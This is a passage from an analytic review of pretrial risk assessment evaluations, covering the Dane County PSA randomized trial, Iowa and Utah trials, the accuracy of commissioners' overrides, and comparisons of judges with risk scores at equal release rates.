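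Mecklenburg's forecast has to hold for longer, and it becomes less certain each month. The difference between the forecast and the actual outcomes also includes the effects of every reform that began around June 2014. The study is useful because it includes records from the magistrate's hearing. Without them, the whole fall in money bail could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the PSA.

Virginia's bail trial compared two sets of agencies over the same months, so its results don't depend on trends over time. It would have been the strongest of the three if it had included more agencies and had fuller records. It still offers reasonable evidence that clearer guidelines make officers' advice more lenient and that judges become more lenient too, but by less.

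### Why an early effect can disappear

Early results are a poor guide to a policy's effect when that effect fades. If Travis County's four-point rise in non-financial release lasted two months and then vanished, the average gain over the first year was about 0.7 points (4 × 2 ÷ 12). An evaluation that stopped after eight weeks would have overstated that gain sixfold. Kentucky's early gain also shrank, but over years rather than weeks.

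Travis County's judges may have kept using the score even though the release rate returned to its old level. They could have been releasing more low-risk people and fewer high-risk ones, much as Virginia's sentencing judges changed who went to prison without changing the total number.

As in Kentucky, the fading of the effect is less certain than the initial effect, because other changes could have altered release rates in the meantime. Sloan and colleagues call this part of their analysis suggestive.

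A better test would compare people just below a cutoff with people just above it every year. If the first group's advantage gradually shrinks, judges are probably relying less on the recommendation, because a general change in crime or in attitudes to bail would affect both groups about equally.

The fading also doesn't show whether judges were right to lose interest in the score. They may have learned that it added little to the criminal record, as Stevenson and Doleac's reading of Virginia suggests. But the same decline could occur with a useful score if training lapsed or untrained judges joined the bench.

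In Mecklenburg County, unlike in the other rollouts, release without payment stayed above the forecast until the study period ended in December 2015, 18 months after the change. This may be because the county not only gave magistrates and judges a new report but also changed what it expected of them. The gain may not have lasted much longer, though. By 2017 the county's jail population had returned to about its old level, even as arrests continued to fall.

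## Randomized trials of showing judges the recommendation

Anyone studying a rollout has to estimate what judges would have done without the tool. A court can measure this more directly by withholding the tool from a random share of cases and comparing decisions with and without it over the same months. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the PSA for two and a half years. The first year's data suggest that most of the agreement between decisions and recommendations would have happened without the tool.

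### Two earlier experiments

A New York experiment used a similar comparison more than 50 years earlier. The Manhattan Bail Project, the first project of the Vera Institute of Justice, founded in 1961, recommended defendants for release. Staff gave the recommendation to the judge in some eligible cases and withheld it in others.

Withholding some recommendations makes it possible to measure their effect. Suppose judges release 50 of every 100 people when they see staff's recommendation for release, and 20 of every 100 similar people when staff withhold it. The recommendation then accounts for 30 of the 50 releases. But a judge who hears nothing about a defendant may assume that staff found a reason not to recommend release, much as Virginia's sentencing judges may have treated a missing tick as a bad sign. That assumption would make the judge stricter in the withheld cases and make the recommendation's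 effect look larger than it is.

Two decades later, researchers in Philadelphia randomized judges instead of cases. In 1981 and 1982, eight randomly chosen judges of the city's Municipal Court used draft bail guidelines, and eight others did not (Goldkamp and Gottfredson 1993). *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (Goldkamp and Gottfredson 1984) concluded that the guidelines made bail more consistent and equitable while limiting misconduct among released defendants.

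That experiment assigned the guidelines by judge rather than by case, so judges in the comparison group had less chance to learn them. But with only 16 judges, chance differences between the groups are an even bigger concern than with the 29 agencies in Virginia's bail trial.

### How the Dane County trial worked

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners who run first appearances in Dane County received the PSA report in a random half of these hearings. Researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab designed the trial with the county and followed each case for two years.

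In the trial described in Greiner, Halen and colleagues' interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order. Court staff printed the PSA report for the commissioner and both lawyers if the number was even, and the software blocked printing if it was odd. The court clerk usually read out the number at the start of the hearing, so anyone present could notice a missing report. After the first year, the two groups looked similar. Felony charges made up 69.9% of the cases with a report and 70.4% of those without, and the average new-arrest scores were 3.59 and 3.56.

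Because everyone in the courtroom knew that odd-numbered cases had no report, its absence could not suggest anything about the defendant.

Around the same time, the county also shortened the wait for a first hearing (2016), cut back on drug testing (2017) and expanded text reminders about court dates (2018). These changes would have made a before-and-after comparison hard to interpret, but they applied to odd and even cases alike.

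Besides the scores and the recommendation, the report gave the defendant's criminal history, which court staff had compiled by searching more databases than a commissioner could during a hearing. The report could also affect a defendant without changing the commissioner's decision. When a commissioner ordered supervision without setting its level, the pretrial office used the framework's level in even-numbered cases and its own judgement in odd-numbered ones. Supervision could therefore explain part of any difference in behaviour between the two groups of defendants.

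One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He told the researchers he looked first at the failure-to-appear score and recent missed court dates, then at whether another case was pending, then at the new-arrest score. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards rather than evidence. If his decisions moved closer to the recommendation, the scores or the criminal history may have been the reason. Like most rollouts, the trial had no third group in which the commissioner saw scores without a recommendation.

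### Agreement with the report hidden and shown

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, using only each person's first arrest in the study. The table sorts these cases by the framework's recommendation and the commissioner's order.

| | Report hidden | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond advised and ordered | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail advised and ordered | 149 | 173 |
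| Signature bond advised, cash bail ordered (harsh override) | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail advised, signature bond ordered (lenient override) | 195 | 162 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

With the report hidden, 659 of 943 decisions matched the recommendation. With the report shown, 716 of 948 did. If D(1) is the commissioner's decision with the report, D(0) the decision without it and R the recommendation, the effect on agreement is:

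P(D(1) = R) − P(D(0) = R) = 75.5% − 69.9% ≈ 5.6 percentage points

Allowing for chance, the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points.

Only about one in 13 of the matches in the second column is due to the report. With the report hidden, the commissioner ordered signature bonds in 75% of cases and the framework's recommendation was a signature bond in 64%, so the two would match in about 57% of cases by chance alone. They matched in about 70%, and the other 13 points are presumably because the decisions and the recommendations were both based partly on the criminal record.

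The 5.6 points is a net figure. If the report led the commissioner to depart from the recommendation in two cases out of 100, it must have led him to follow it in nearly eight others.

The overall rate of signature bonds was nearly the same with the report hidden (74.8%) and shown (74.4%), because showing it made both kinds of override less common and the two changes offset each other.

Most of the change was an increase in cash bail for people the framework rated as risky. When the framework recommended cash bail, the commissioner ordered it in 43% of cases without the report and 52% with it. When the framework recommended a signature bond, he ordered one in 85% of cases without the report and 89% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Even with the report, he rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

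### Which decisions changed

The interim report covers 2,262 arrests from the first year, including repeat arrests of the same people. Commissioners who saw the risk assessment report ordered more signature bonds than those who did not see it when the new-arrest score was 2 or 3, and fewer when it was 4, 5 or 6.

The final results cover all 30 months and show the same pattern. Danser and colleagues, who summarised them in January 2024, give the example of people with a new-arrest score of 5.

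| Decision at a new-arrest score of 5 | Report hidden | Report shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

Commissioners who saw the report required money bail from 13 more of every 100 people with this score. Nearly all of the increase was in bail of $500 or less, which some defendants could presumably pay to go home. The two-point rise in bail above $500 could easily be chance.

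It is harder to tell which part of the report mattered. In the interim data, people with the flag for violent arrest were about 15 percentage points less likely to get a signature bond when the report was available. But Hanson said he paid little attention to the flag, because a yes-or-no label seemed too coarse. People with the flag often have long criminal records, which the report sets out more clearly than the usual papers do. Those records or the other scores may have caused the stricter decisions.

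Greiner and colleagues also found that the variance in cash bail amounts was about half as large when the report was available. They took this as evidence that the PSA made bail more uniform. The finding is fragile, because variance is very sensitive to extreme values and one bail in the data was $1 million. Two bails of that size among 1,131 cases would be enough to produce the whole difference.

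The report may have affected men and women differently. In the first-arrest data that Imai and colleagues published, women got signature bonds in 79% of cases without the report and 84% with it. For men, the rates were 74% without it and 72% with it. Each group had only about 200 women, so the five-point difference could be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in the decisions.

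### No detectable change in what happened afterwards

The county had hoped that better-informed decisions would reduce crime, missed court dates, jail time or racial disparities. Danser and colleagues found no significant change in any of these. People had a new arrest or citation before their case ended in 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it. There was no sign of harm either. (Whether the commissioner's decisions became more accurate is a separate question, which these totals can't answer.)

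If cases kept arriving at the same rate as in the first twelve months, the full trial had about 5,650 cases, enough to estimate a difference in rearrest rates to within about 2.3 percentage points. The null result therefore makes a large effect on rearrest unlikely in either direction, but a small one is still possible.

The first year's data alone were much weaker. They could not rule out a difference of 3.5 points in missed court dates, and the range for the difference in average time in jail was −10.5 to 2.9 days. Greiner and colleagues warned in 2020 that it was too early to draw conclusions from these data.

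Showing judges the report should have been expected to have only a small effect on misconduct, because it changed few decisions. Suppose it changed the bail decision in 6 cases out of 100, and the kind of bail affects whether 30% of those people commit misconduct. Then at most about two people in every 100 would behave differently, too few for the trial to detect reliably. Some decisions also moved towards cash bail and others towards signature bonds, so their effects on misconduct would partly cancel.

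### Two explanations, both uncertain

Danser and colleagues offer two other explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) rates the tool's failure-to-appear score as poor at predicting missed court dates and its new-arrest score as fair at predicting new arrests. But in the New Mexico felony cases described earlier, attendance fell steeply as the failure-to-appear score rose.

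The Dane County pattern may also make the score look worse than it was. The figures leave out people who stayed in jail throughout, who may have been the riskiest, and closer supervision and court reminders may have improved attendance among high-scoring people.

The other explanation is that bail hardly affects behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would commit misconduct if released on a signature bond but not if given, say, low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way under either. If so, even a perfect risk score could do little to reduce misconduct by improving bail decisions.

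Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the report led commissioners to require cash bail from 13 more in every 100. If the 5% figure also applies to those 13, cash bail would have prevented misconduct by fewer than one of them.

The 5% figure is difficult to estimate because no one can observe the same person under both kinds of bail. Comparing people given one kind with people given the other would be misleading, since commissioners set cash bail for people they consider riskier. Imai and colleagues faced a related problem in their analysis of the interim data. They adjusted for recorded facts about each case, but defence lawyers and prosecutors sometimes told the commissioner things that the data did not include. The researchers therefore tested how much this missing information could change their results.

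Neither explanation accounts well for why jail time didn't change, since it depends on the commissioner's order and whether the person can pay. More likely, the report led to more cash bail for some people and less for others, and much of the extra bail was low.

If weak prediction is the main problem, a better score might improve outcomes. If bail rarely changes behaviour, the county would gain more from measures that do, such as court reminders if they prove effective, or from requiring cash bail less often. Danser and colleagues planned to check whether these explanations also hold at their other sites.

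### Mostly one commissioner

Thousands of cases give a fairly precise estimate of how the report affected Hanson's decisions, but Hanson's cases, however many, show little about how it would affect other judges. If reliance on the PSA varies as widely as Kentucky judges' use of their state's default did, the effect on another commissioner's decisions could have been several times as large, or zero.

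Hanson was also unusually favourable towards the PSA. He called it "the best tool I have" and said he would be astonished if it had no effect on outcomes. He often asked lawyers to explain why they disagreed with the report, and if nobody else mentioned it, court staff often did. The tool's small effect on his decisions therefore wasn't because the court ignored it. A more sceptical commissioner might have relied on it less.

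On the other hand, Hanson already weighed most of the factors in the PSA, so he may have learned little from the report. It might have changed more decisions by someone less experienced or without easy access to criminal records.

### Whether he learned to guess the hidden scores

In Dane County, the same person decided cases with and without the PSA, often on the same afternoon, so the trial could not fully separate the treatment from the comparison group, as a drug trial usually can. Hanson told the researchers that as he grew familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing its results in the odd-numbered cases, where he wasn't shown them. He could seldom be sure, because staff had access to more records than he did.

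If he acted on those guesses, the PSA influenced some of the decisions in the comparison group, and the measured effect is too small. Let E be the full effect of the report on agreement, compared with a court that had never adopted the PSA, and let k be the share of that effect that carried over to the hidden cases. Then:

measured effect = (1 − k) × E

The table shows what the 5.6-point difference would mean for several values of k.

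| Share of effect carried over (k) | Full effect (E) | Agreement if the court had never used the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 points | 69.9% |
| 25% | 7.5 points | 68.0% |
| 50% | 11.3 points | 64.2% |
| 70% | 18.8 points | 56.7% |

In the last row, the commissioner would have agreed with the PSA no more often than chance if he had never seen it. That is hard to believe, because he was reading much of the same criminal history. Learning could have hidden perhaps half of the PSA's effect, but even then most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool.

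Comparing the early months of the trial with the later ones could reveal such learning. If Hanson was getting better at guessing, agreement in odd-numbered cases should have risen over time and the gap between the two groups should have narrowed. The 1,891 cases come from the first year, when he had the least practice.

Repeat arrests could let a report influence a later decision more directly. The same person could come before Hanson with an even case number in March and an odd one in June, and he might remember the earlier report. Ben-Michael et al. and Imai et al. avoid this by using only first arrests, though he could still have learned from other people's reports. This restriction also avoids a second problem, which *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) addresses. People enter the trial again only if police arrest them again, and the first bail decision may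 affect whether that happens, so the people with second arrests in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a trial like this can also affect how judges treat the reports they do see. In their model, a judge has a default decision for each case. When the tool recommends something else, the judge switches with a probability that depends on earlier cases. They consider three ways this could work:

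- A judge who sees the tool more often may rely on it more. People like to decide consistently, and a judge who has a score in only half the cases may prefer to ignore it in all of them.
- A judge who sees many "high risk" results may start to disregard them, because there is a limit to how many people the judge is willing to detain.
- A judge who learns of the tool's mistakes may lose trust in it.

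Suppose a judge follows the tool only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows it in half the cases would find no effect, although full adoption would change every decision in which the judge and the tool disagreed. Alternatively, a judge who sees the tool in every case would see about twice as many high-risk results as in the trial and might respond less to each one. The trial could therefore understate or overstate what the PSA would do if commissioners saw it in every case.

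Raji and Liu rely on psychological research and mathematical models, so they don't establish that Hanson behaved in any of these ways. But they identify an assumption that the trial couldn't test. They point to experiments in other fields that randomly vary the share of people in each group who receive a treatment. A court could do the same by giving some judges the report in a quarter of their cases and others in three quarters. This would require many judges, whereas the Dane County trial relied mostly on one.

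### Trials in Iowa and Utah

The same research team began trials in two Iowa counties in 2018. Polk County randomized by booking number, so a person could be in different groups after different arrests, as in Dane County. Linn County randomized by a personal identification number, so each person stayed in the same group.

The foundation that funded the PSA asked for results by December of that year, against the researchers' advice. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) explains why the figures could not support any conclusion. Only 4,266 of the 6,690 cases counted in Polk County and 234 of the 607 in Linn County had closed. The closed cases probably involved less serious charges and people with shorter criminal records than the open ones. The researchers declined to endorse their own numbers and asked to run the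 trials for the planned two years, with two more for follow-up.

Imai and colleagues report on a Utah trial of 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges decided online without a hearing, and the team randomized by defendant. No lawyers took part at that stage, whereas in Dane County the PSA could also influence decisions through lawyers' arguments. The table compares the two trials. The Utah agreement rates assume that the published override percentages are shares of all cases, the reading that best fits the other counts.

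| | Dane County, hidden | Dane County, shown | Utah, hidden | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42% | 48% |
| Harsh overrides | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Lenient overrides | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release without payment | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |

Showing the PSA raised agreement by about six percentage points in both Utah and Dane County, even though agreement was almost 30 points lower in Utah. The gap in agreement rates is therefore not evidence that Dane County's commissioner relied on the tool far more than Utah's judges did.

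In Utah, showing judges the PSA also raised the overall rate of release without payment by about five percentage points, probably because the recommendations were much milder than the judges' own decisions. Judges usually set cash bail even when the tool recommended release without payment, so moving towards the recommendation nearly always meant more leniency. In Dane County, the framework's recommendations were somewhat harsher than the commissioner's decisions, and his changes went in both directions. The same tool can therefore make one court more lenient and leave another's release rate unchanged, depending on how its recommendations compare with what judges already do.

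New arrests again changed little. On the same reading of the Utah figures, about 16% of people had a new arrest or citation within two years when the judge had not seen the PSA, and about 17% when the judge had. The difference could be due to chance.

Poor prediction is a less convincing explanation here than in Dane County, because the Utah recommendations did separate people by risk. Among people given cash bail by judges who didn't have the PSA, 14.0% of those it would have recommended for release had a new arrest or citation, compared with 23.1% of the others. The result is easier to explain by the small number of decisions that changed, by bail having little effect on behaviour, or by both.

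## Dane County: did seeing the score make decisions more accurate

The PSA report moved the Dane County commissioner's decisions slightly closer to the recommendations, which could have made them better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) devised a way to test whether the decisions improved, even though nobody can see how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. They detected no change in how often the commissioner was right. They also found that following the recommendation in every case would have produced more needless cash bail than he ordered.

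### What counts as a correct decision

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond.

| | Would behave on a signature bond | Would commit misconduct on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner orders a signature bond | Correct | Missed risk |
| Commissioner orders cash bail | Needless cash bail | Correct |

The researchers analyzed missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests separately, so the same decision can be correct by one measure and mistaken by another. For example, cash bail for someone who would miss court but commit no crime is correct in the first analysis and needless in the other two.

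The definition counts cash bail as correct even when it prevents nothing, as when a man would miss court under either kind of bail. Many of the "correct" cash bail decisions are probably like this, since Danser and colleagues estimate that the kind of bail affects misconduct for only about 5% of arrested people. The method therefore measures how well the commissioner sorted people by risk, but it is a poor measure of how much misconduct he prevented. Imai and colleagues tried to separate the people whom cash bail would restrain from those it would not, but they needed stronger assumptions.

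### How the unknown term cancels

Missed risks are easy to count, because these people were on signature bonds and the court recorded what they did. Needless cash bail is hidden by the selective labels problem. It can, however, be written as a subtraction:

needless cash bail = share who would behave on a signature bond − share who got a signature bond and behaved

Court records give the second share but not the first. The trial split cases at random, though, so the share of people who would behave on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. When researchers compare the groups, it cancels:

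change in needless cash bail = −(change in the share who got a signature bond and behaved)

(The *PNAS* article prints one step of this derivation with a sign reversed. The Ben-Michael and colleagues preprint from 2024 has it right.)

Suppose each group has 100 people, and the commissioner orders signature bonds for 75 in each. With the report hidden, 50 of those 75 behave and 25 commit misconduct. With the report shown, 53 behave and 22 commit misconduct, so there are three fewer missed risks. The table shows how many people get cash bail needlessly under different guesses about how many of the 100 would behave on a signature bond.

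| Would behave, out of 100 | Needless cash bail, report hidden | Needless cash bail, report shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 65 | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| 75 | 25 | 22 | −3 |

The number of cases with needless cash bail depends heavily on the guess, but under any guess, the report reduces it by three per 100 cases. The report also reduces missed risks by three, so it prevents six mistakes per 100 cases in total, though we still don't know how many remain.

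### Mistakes with the report hidden and shown

The commissioner ordered 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases with the report hidden and, by coincidence, 705 in the 948 cases with it shown. The report could therefore have made him more accurate only by changing who got them. Better choices would have meant less misconduct among the people on signature bonds.

The table uses counts that Imai and colleagues published from an earlier version of the data. The last two columns are calculated from those counts, with missed risks and needless cash bail weighted equally.

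| Type of misconduct | On signature bonds, report hidden | On signature bonds, report shown | Change in total mistakes, per 100 cases | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 218 of 705 | 221 of 705 | +0.8 | −7 to +8 |
| New arrest | 211 of 705 | 202 of 705 | −1.7 | −9 to +6 |
| New violent arrest | 36 of 705 | 44 of 705 | +2.0 | −3 to +7 |

For new arrests, missed risks fell by 1.07 per 100 cases and needless cash bail fell by 0.67, for a total of 1.74 fewer mistakes per 100 cases. Mistakes rose slightly for the other two outcomes. The changes for all three outcomes could easily be due to chance.

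The published analysis uses revised data, in which 18% of people missed a court date rather than 29%. It also adjusts for age, race, sex, criminal record and PSA scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues again found no significant change in missed risks, needless cash bail or the two combined, for any type of misconduct. They also found none among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants.

They describe these estimates as relatively precise, which seems generous given how few decisions the report changed. It raised agreement with the recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. If those were the only decisions it changed, and every change corrected a mistake, mistakes would have fallen by 5.6 per 100 cases, which is within the range for new arrests in the table. Even then, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant improvement only about one time in three. The result is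 good evidence against a very large gain in accuracy, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

The results by sex and race are even weaker. The trial included so few women that a simple comparison could miss an increase or decrease of 15 mistakes per 100 women.

Other studies of the PSA give conflicting answers. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, summarise three unpublished before-and-after studies of reforms that included the PSA. Two found that release without payment rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no matching change in missed court dates or new crime. The third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crime from 20% to 15%. If the PSA caused these changes, it probably improved decisions in those places, but other parts of each reform may have caused them.

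### Whether the report improved his overrides

The overall error rate combines cases where the commissioner followed the advice with cases where he overrode it. Evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse is limited, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in their review. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for such evidence by splitting the cases by the framework's recommendation.

When the framework recommended cash bail, a signature bond was a lenient override, and it was correct if the person then committed no misconduct. The commissioner overrode the recommendation this way in 57% of these cases with the report hidden and 48% with it shown, a fall of about eight points before rounding. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the overrides he gave up would have been correct.

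Suppose that when the judge can't see the report, he gives signature bonds to 57 of every 100 people for whom the framework recommends cash bail, and 40 of those 57 commit no misconduct. When he can see it, he gives signature bonds to 49.

| Who loses a signature bond | Correct overrides left | Wrong overrides left |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people who would have committed misconduct | 40 | 9 |
| Eight people chosen at random | About 34 | About 15 |
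| Eight people who would have behaved | 32 | 17 |

In the first row, the report has helped the judge tell good overrides from bad ones. In the second, he has only become stricter. In the third, he has given up eight correct overrides.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in correct overrides, wrong overrides, or the difference between them. But the data can barely distinguish the three rows. Each group had about 340 such cases, so the margin of error on the difference between correct and wrong overrides is roughly 10 points either way, and even the first row would change that difference by only eight points.

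When the framework recommended a signature bond, cash bail was a harsh override, and it was correct if the person would otherwise have committed misconduct. No one can observe what the person would have done, but the same subtraction works within these cases. If the report led to fewer missed risks, it must have led to more correct harsh overrides. Again, the number of correct overrides did not change significantly. The report reduced harsh overrides in these cases by about 3.4 percentage points, far less than the margin of error of roughly nine points.

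Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the commissioner "does not necessarily override the PSA recommendations correctly". This is a fair description of a null result. The analysis tested whether seeing the recommendations made him better at overriding them, and found no clear evidence that it did. He could still have been very good or very bad at overriding them, both with the report and without it.

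### The commissioner against the recommendation alone

A more direct test of the commissioner's overrides is to compare his decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the framework's recommendation every time. The results can differ only where he overrode the recommendation, so the comparison tests whether his overrides did more good than harm. The trial had no group in which the recommendation was always followed.

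When the report was hidden, about 21 of every 100 decisions were more lenient than its recommendation and nine were harsher. We can check how the lenient decisions turned out, because those people were given signature bonds instead of the recommended cash bail and their behaviour is on record. Suppose 15 of the 21 behaved and six did not. Following the recommendation would then have meant 15 more unnecessary cash bails and six fewer signature bonds for people who went on to misbehave.

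Researchers can give only a range because of the nine harsh overrides. The recommendation for these nine people was a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved with one. The table shows the two extremes.

| Recommendation compared with the commissioner, per 100 cases | If all nine would have behaved | If none would have behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Needless cash bail | 6 more | 15 more |
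| Missed risks | 6 fewer | 3 more |
| Total mistakes | No difference | 18 more |

Here the recommendation leads to more needless cash bail whatever the nine would have done, while missed risks could be higher or lower. The trial's actual results have the same pattern. Needless cash bail was significantly higher under the recommendation for all three types of misconduct, and missed risks generally did not differ significantly. The increase in needless cash bail was clearest for non-white and male defendants. For white and female defendants, the results for missed court dates and new arrests were not significant.

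The first result is fairly secure, probably because the real data had many more lenient overrides (195) than harsh ones (89) when the report was hidden. Even if all 89 people given harsh overrides would have behaved, the recommendation would still have produced more needless cash bail as long as at least 90 of the 195 people given lenient ones behaved.

Having two randomized groups also narrows the range. Suppose the framework recommends a signature bond, the commissioner orders one, and the person behaves in 42 of every 100 cases with the report hidden and 45 of every 100 with it shown. Because the groups are alike, at least 45 of every 100 people in the hidden-report group must also be people who are recommended a signature bond and would behave on one. So at least three of the nine people given harsh overrides in that group would have behaved on a signature bond, which rules out the right-hand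 column of the table.

### How much each mistake should count

Whether the commissioner did better overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a missed risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues write the total cost as:

cost = missed risks + w × needless cash bail

Here w is how bad a needless cash bail is relative to a missed risk, so at w = 0.5 one missed risk is as bad as two needless cash bails. The analysis covered values from 0.01 to 100. The commissioner's decisions were clearly better than the recommendations when w was at least 1.63 for missed court dates, 1.78 for new arrests and 0.35 for new violent arrests. Below those values the comparison was inconclusive.

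Equal weights sound neutral but imply a very lenient bail policy. If a person has a chance p of misconduct on a signature bond, a signature bond has an expected cost of p and cash bail has an expected cost of w(1 − p). Cash bail is the better choice only if:

p > w ÷ (1 + w)

If a missed risk and a needless cash bail are equally bad, cash bail is the right decision only when the chance of misconduct is above 50%. In the New Mexico felony cases, even people with the highest new-arrest score had only about a 40% chance of a new arrest or charge. If Dane County is similar, almost any cash bail looks like a mistake under that weighting. Someone who thinks a missed risk is four times as bad as a needless cash bail would set the cutoff at 20% and might judge the same decisions very differently.

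This matters most for violent crime. Only about 5% of people in the data had a new violent arrest, so by this measure nearly all cash bail is unnecessary, and the more lenient system will nearly always look more accurate.

The framework recommended cash bail in 36% of cases with the report hidden, and the commissioner ordered it in 25%. This difference alone could explain why the recommendation did worse. If a court required cash bail from another 11 people in every 100, chosen at random, perhaps eight of them would have behaved without it. So the comparison is a reasonable criticism of Dane County's cutoffs, but it doesn't show that the commissioner ranked people by risk better than the PSA scores do. A framework that used the same scores with higher cutoffs might have matched or beaten him. Angelova and colleagues, who compare judges with an algorithm at equal release rates, find that the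 algorithm does better than most judges in their mid-Atlantic city.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a language model, Llama 3, in place of the PSA. They gave it each person's PSA inputs, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and asked it to choose a signature bond or cash bail and explain why. Llama 3 would also have required more needless cash bail than the commissioner did, in every group they examined. They told the model to order cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that threshold, so the result may depend on the prompt's wording. The result is also weak evidence about newer and much stronger models.

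### Cases where the report might help

A report that makes no difference on average could still improve some decisions and worsen others, so Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best simple rule about when to show the report. For new arrests, the rule was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the flag for violent arrest was present. In nearly all other cases, the commissioner would do better without it. They suggest that the PSA is useful only in such extreme cases.

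The evidence for that advice is weak. The rule would prevent only about one mistake per 100 cases, compared with never showing the report. The paper also tests opposite rules, which show the report for lower scores and withhold it for higher ones.

| Type of misconduct | Best rule favouring high scores | Best rule favouring low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 0.1 fewer mistakes per 100 cases | 3.2 fewer |
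| New arrest | 1.0 fewer | 0.9 fewer |
| New violent arrest | 0.1 fewer | 2.3 fewer |

For new arrests, the two kinds of rule do about equally well. For the other outcomes, the better rule is to show the report for people with low scores, which is the reverse of the published advice. Searching through many rules will turn up some that look good by luck, so a court would need to test any of these rules on new cases before relying on it.

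### If the report affected behaviour directly

The cancellation requires that the report affect defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. If some defendants behave better after hearing in court that the PSA rates them high risk, the share who would behave on a signature bond differs between the two groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the trial's design guarantees that this assumption holds. That seems too strong, because people often discussed the report openly at these hearings.

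Supervision could also distort the results, because the report sometimes determined how closely the pretrial office supervised a defendant. If this led one more person in every 100 to behave while on a signature bond, missed risks would fall by one, and the subtraction would also show one fewer needless cash bail. The commissioner would appear to have made two fewer mistakes without changing any decision. The measured changes are only about that size, so even a small effect of supervision could hide a real loss of accuracy or create a false gain.

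The method also assumes that reports in earlier cases don't affect later decisions. If the commissioner learned to guess the hidden scores, the comparison would understate any effect on his accuracy, good or bad.

On the other hand, the method doesn't require the assumption that a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge would, which studies comparing lenient and strict judges often need. It relies instead on random assignment of whether the commissioner sees the score in a case. The method also allows the commissioner to use any information, including information missing from the data.

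### Forty per cent of the trial

The accuracy results come from about 40% of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final analysis. The page for their software on CRAN, a public archive of statistical packages, has a blunter warning about the interim data from the earlier Imai paper, which are provided "not to draw substantive conclusions". The abstract of the *PNAS* article has no such warning and states that the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

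Applying the method to every case would shrink the margin of error for new arrests from about seven mistakes per 100 cases to between four and five. If the report prevented 5.6 mistakes per 100 cases, the full trial would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

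## Comparing judges: whose overrides beat the score

The Dane County trial tested mostly one commissioner, but judges may differ in how well they override a score. In the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, Angelova and colleagues compared 62 judges with the score they all saw. They estimate that 90% of the judges released people who committed more misconduct than an equal number chosen by the score would have. The other 10% did better than the score.

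The detailed figures below come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10%.

### Sixty-two judges and one score

The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Every judge had the score, so the study compares decisions judges made with the score to decisions based on the score alone. It can't show how the judges would have decided without the score.

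The city's tool adds up points for facts such as prior arrests, pending charges and age at first arrest. The total for the risk of a new arrest runs from 0 to 30, but judges see it condensed to a scale of 1 to 6. A total of 19 or more becomes a 6, which brings a recommendation to detain.

Judges' release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. The score on the report also changes from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop combines the effects of the recommendation and the score.

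The judges rejected 54% of the tool's recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. They released 83% of defendants, close to the 84.5% the tool recommended releasing, but they disagreed with it about which defendants to release. They released about 3,100 defendants against its advice and detained about 3,800 against it.

Among people released against the advice, 29% missed court or were arrested again before their case ended, compared with 14% of those released in line with it. The score clearly predicts risk somewhat. But the gap doesn't show that the lenient overrides were mistakes, since even a judge who released only the safest people in the top risk category would see more misconduct among them than among people with low scores.

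### Comparing at the same release rate

A strict judge has an advantage in any simple comparison of misconduct among released people. Someone who frees only the safest 70% should see less trouble than someone who frees 95%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 people, they rank defendants by score and estimate how the 80% with the lowest scores would have behaved:

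difference = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the score had chosen the same share

A judge who overrides the tool only to release more or fewer people still follows its ranking, so the difference is zero. A positive difference means the judge released riskier people than they would have by following the ranking.

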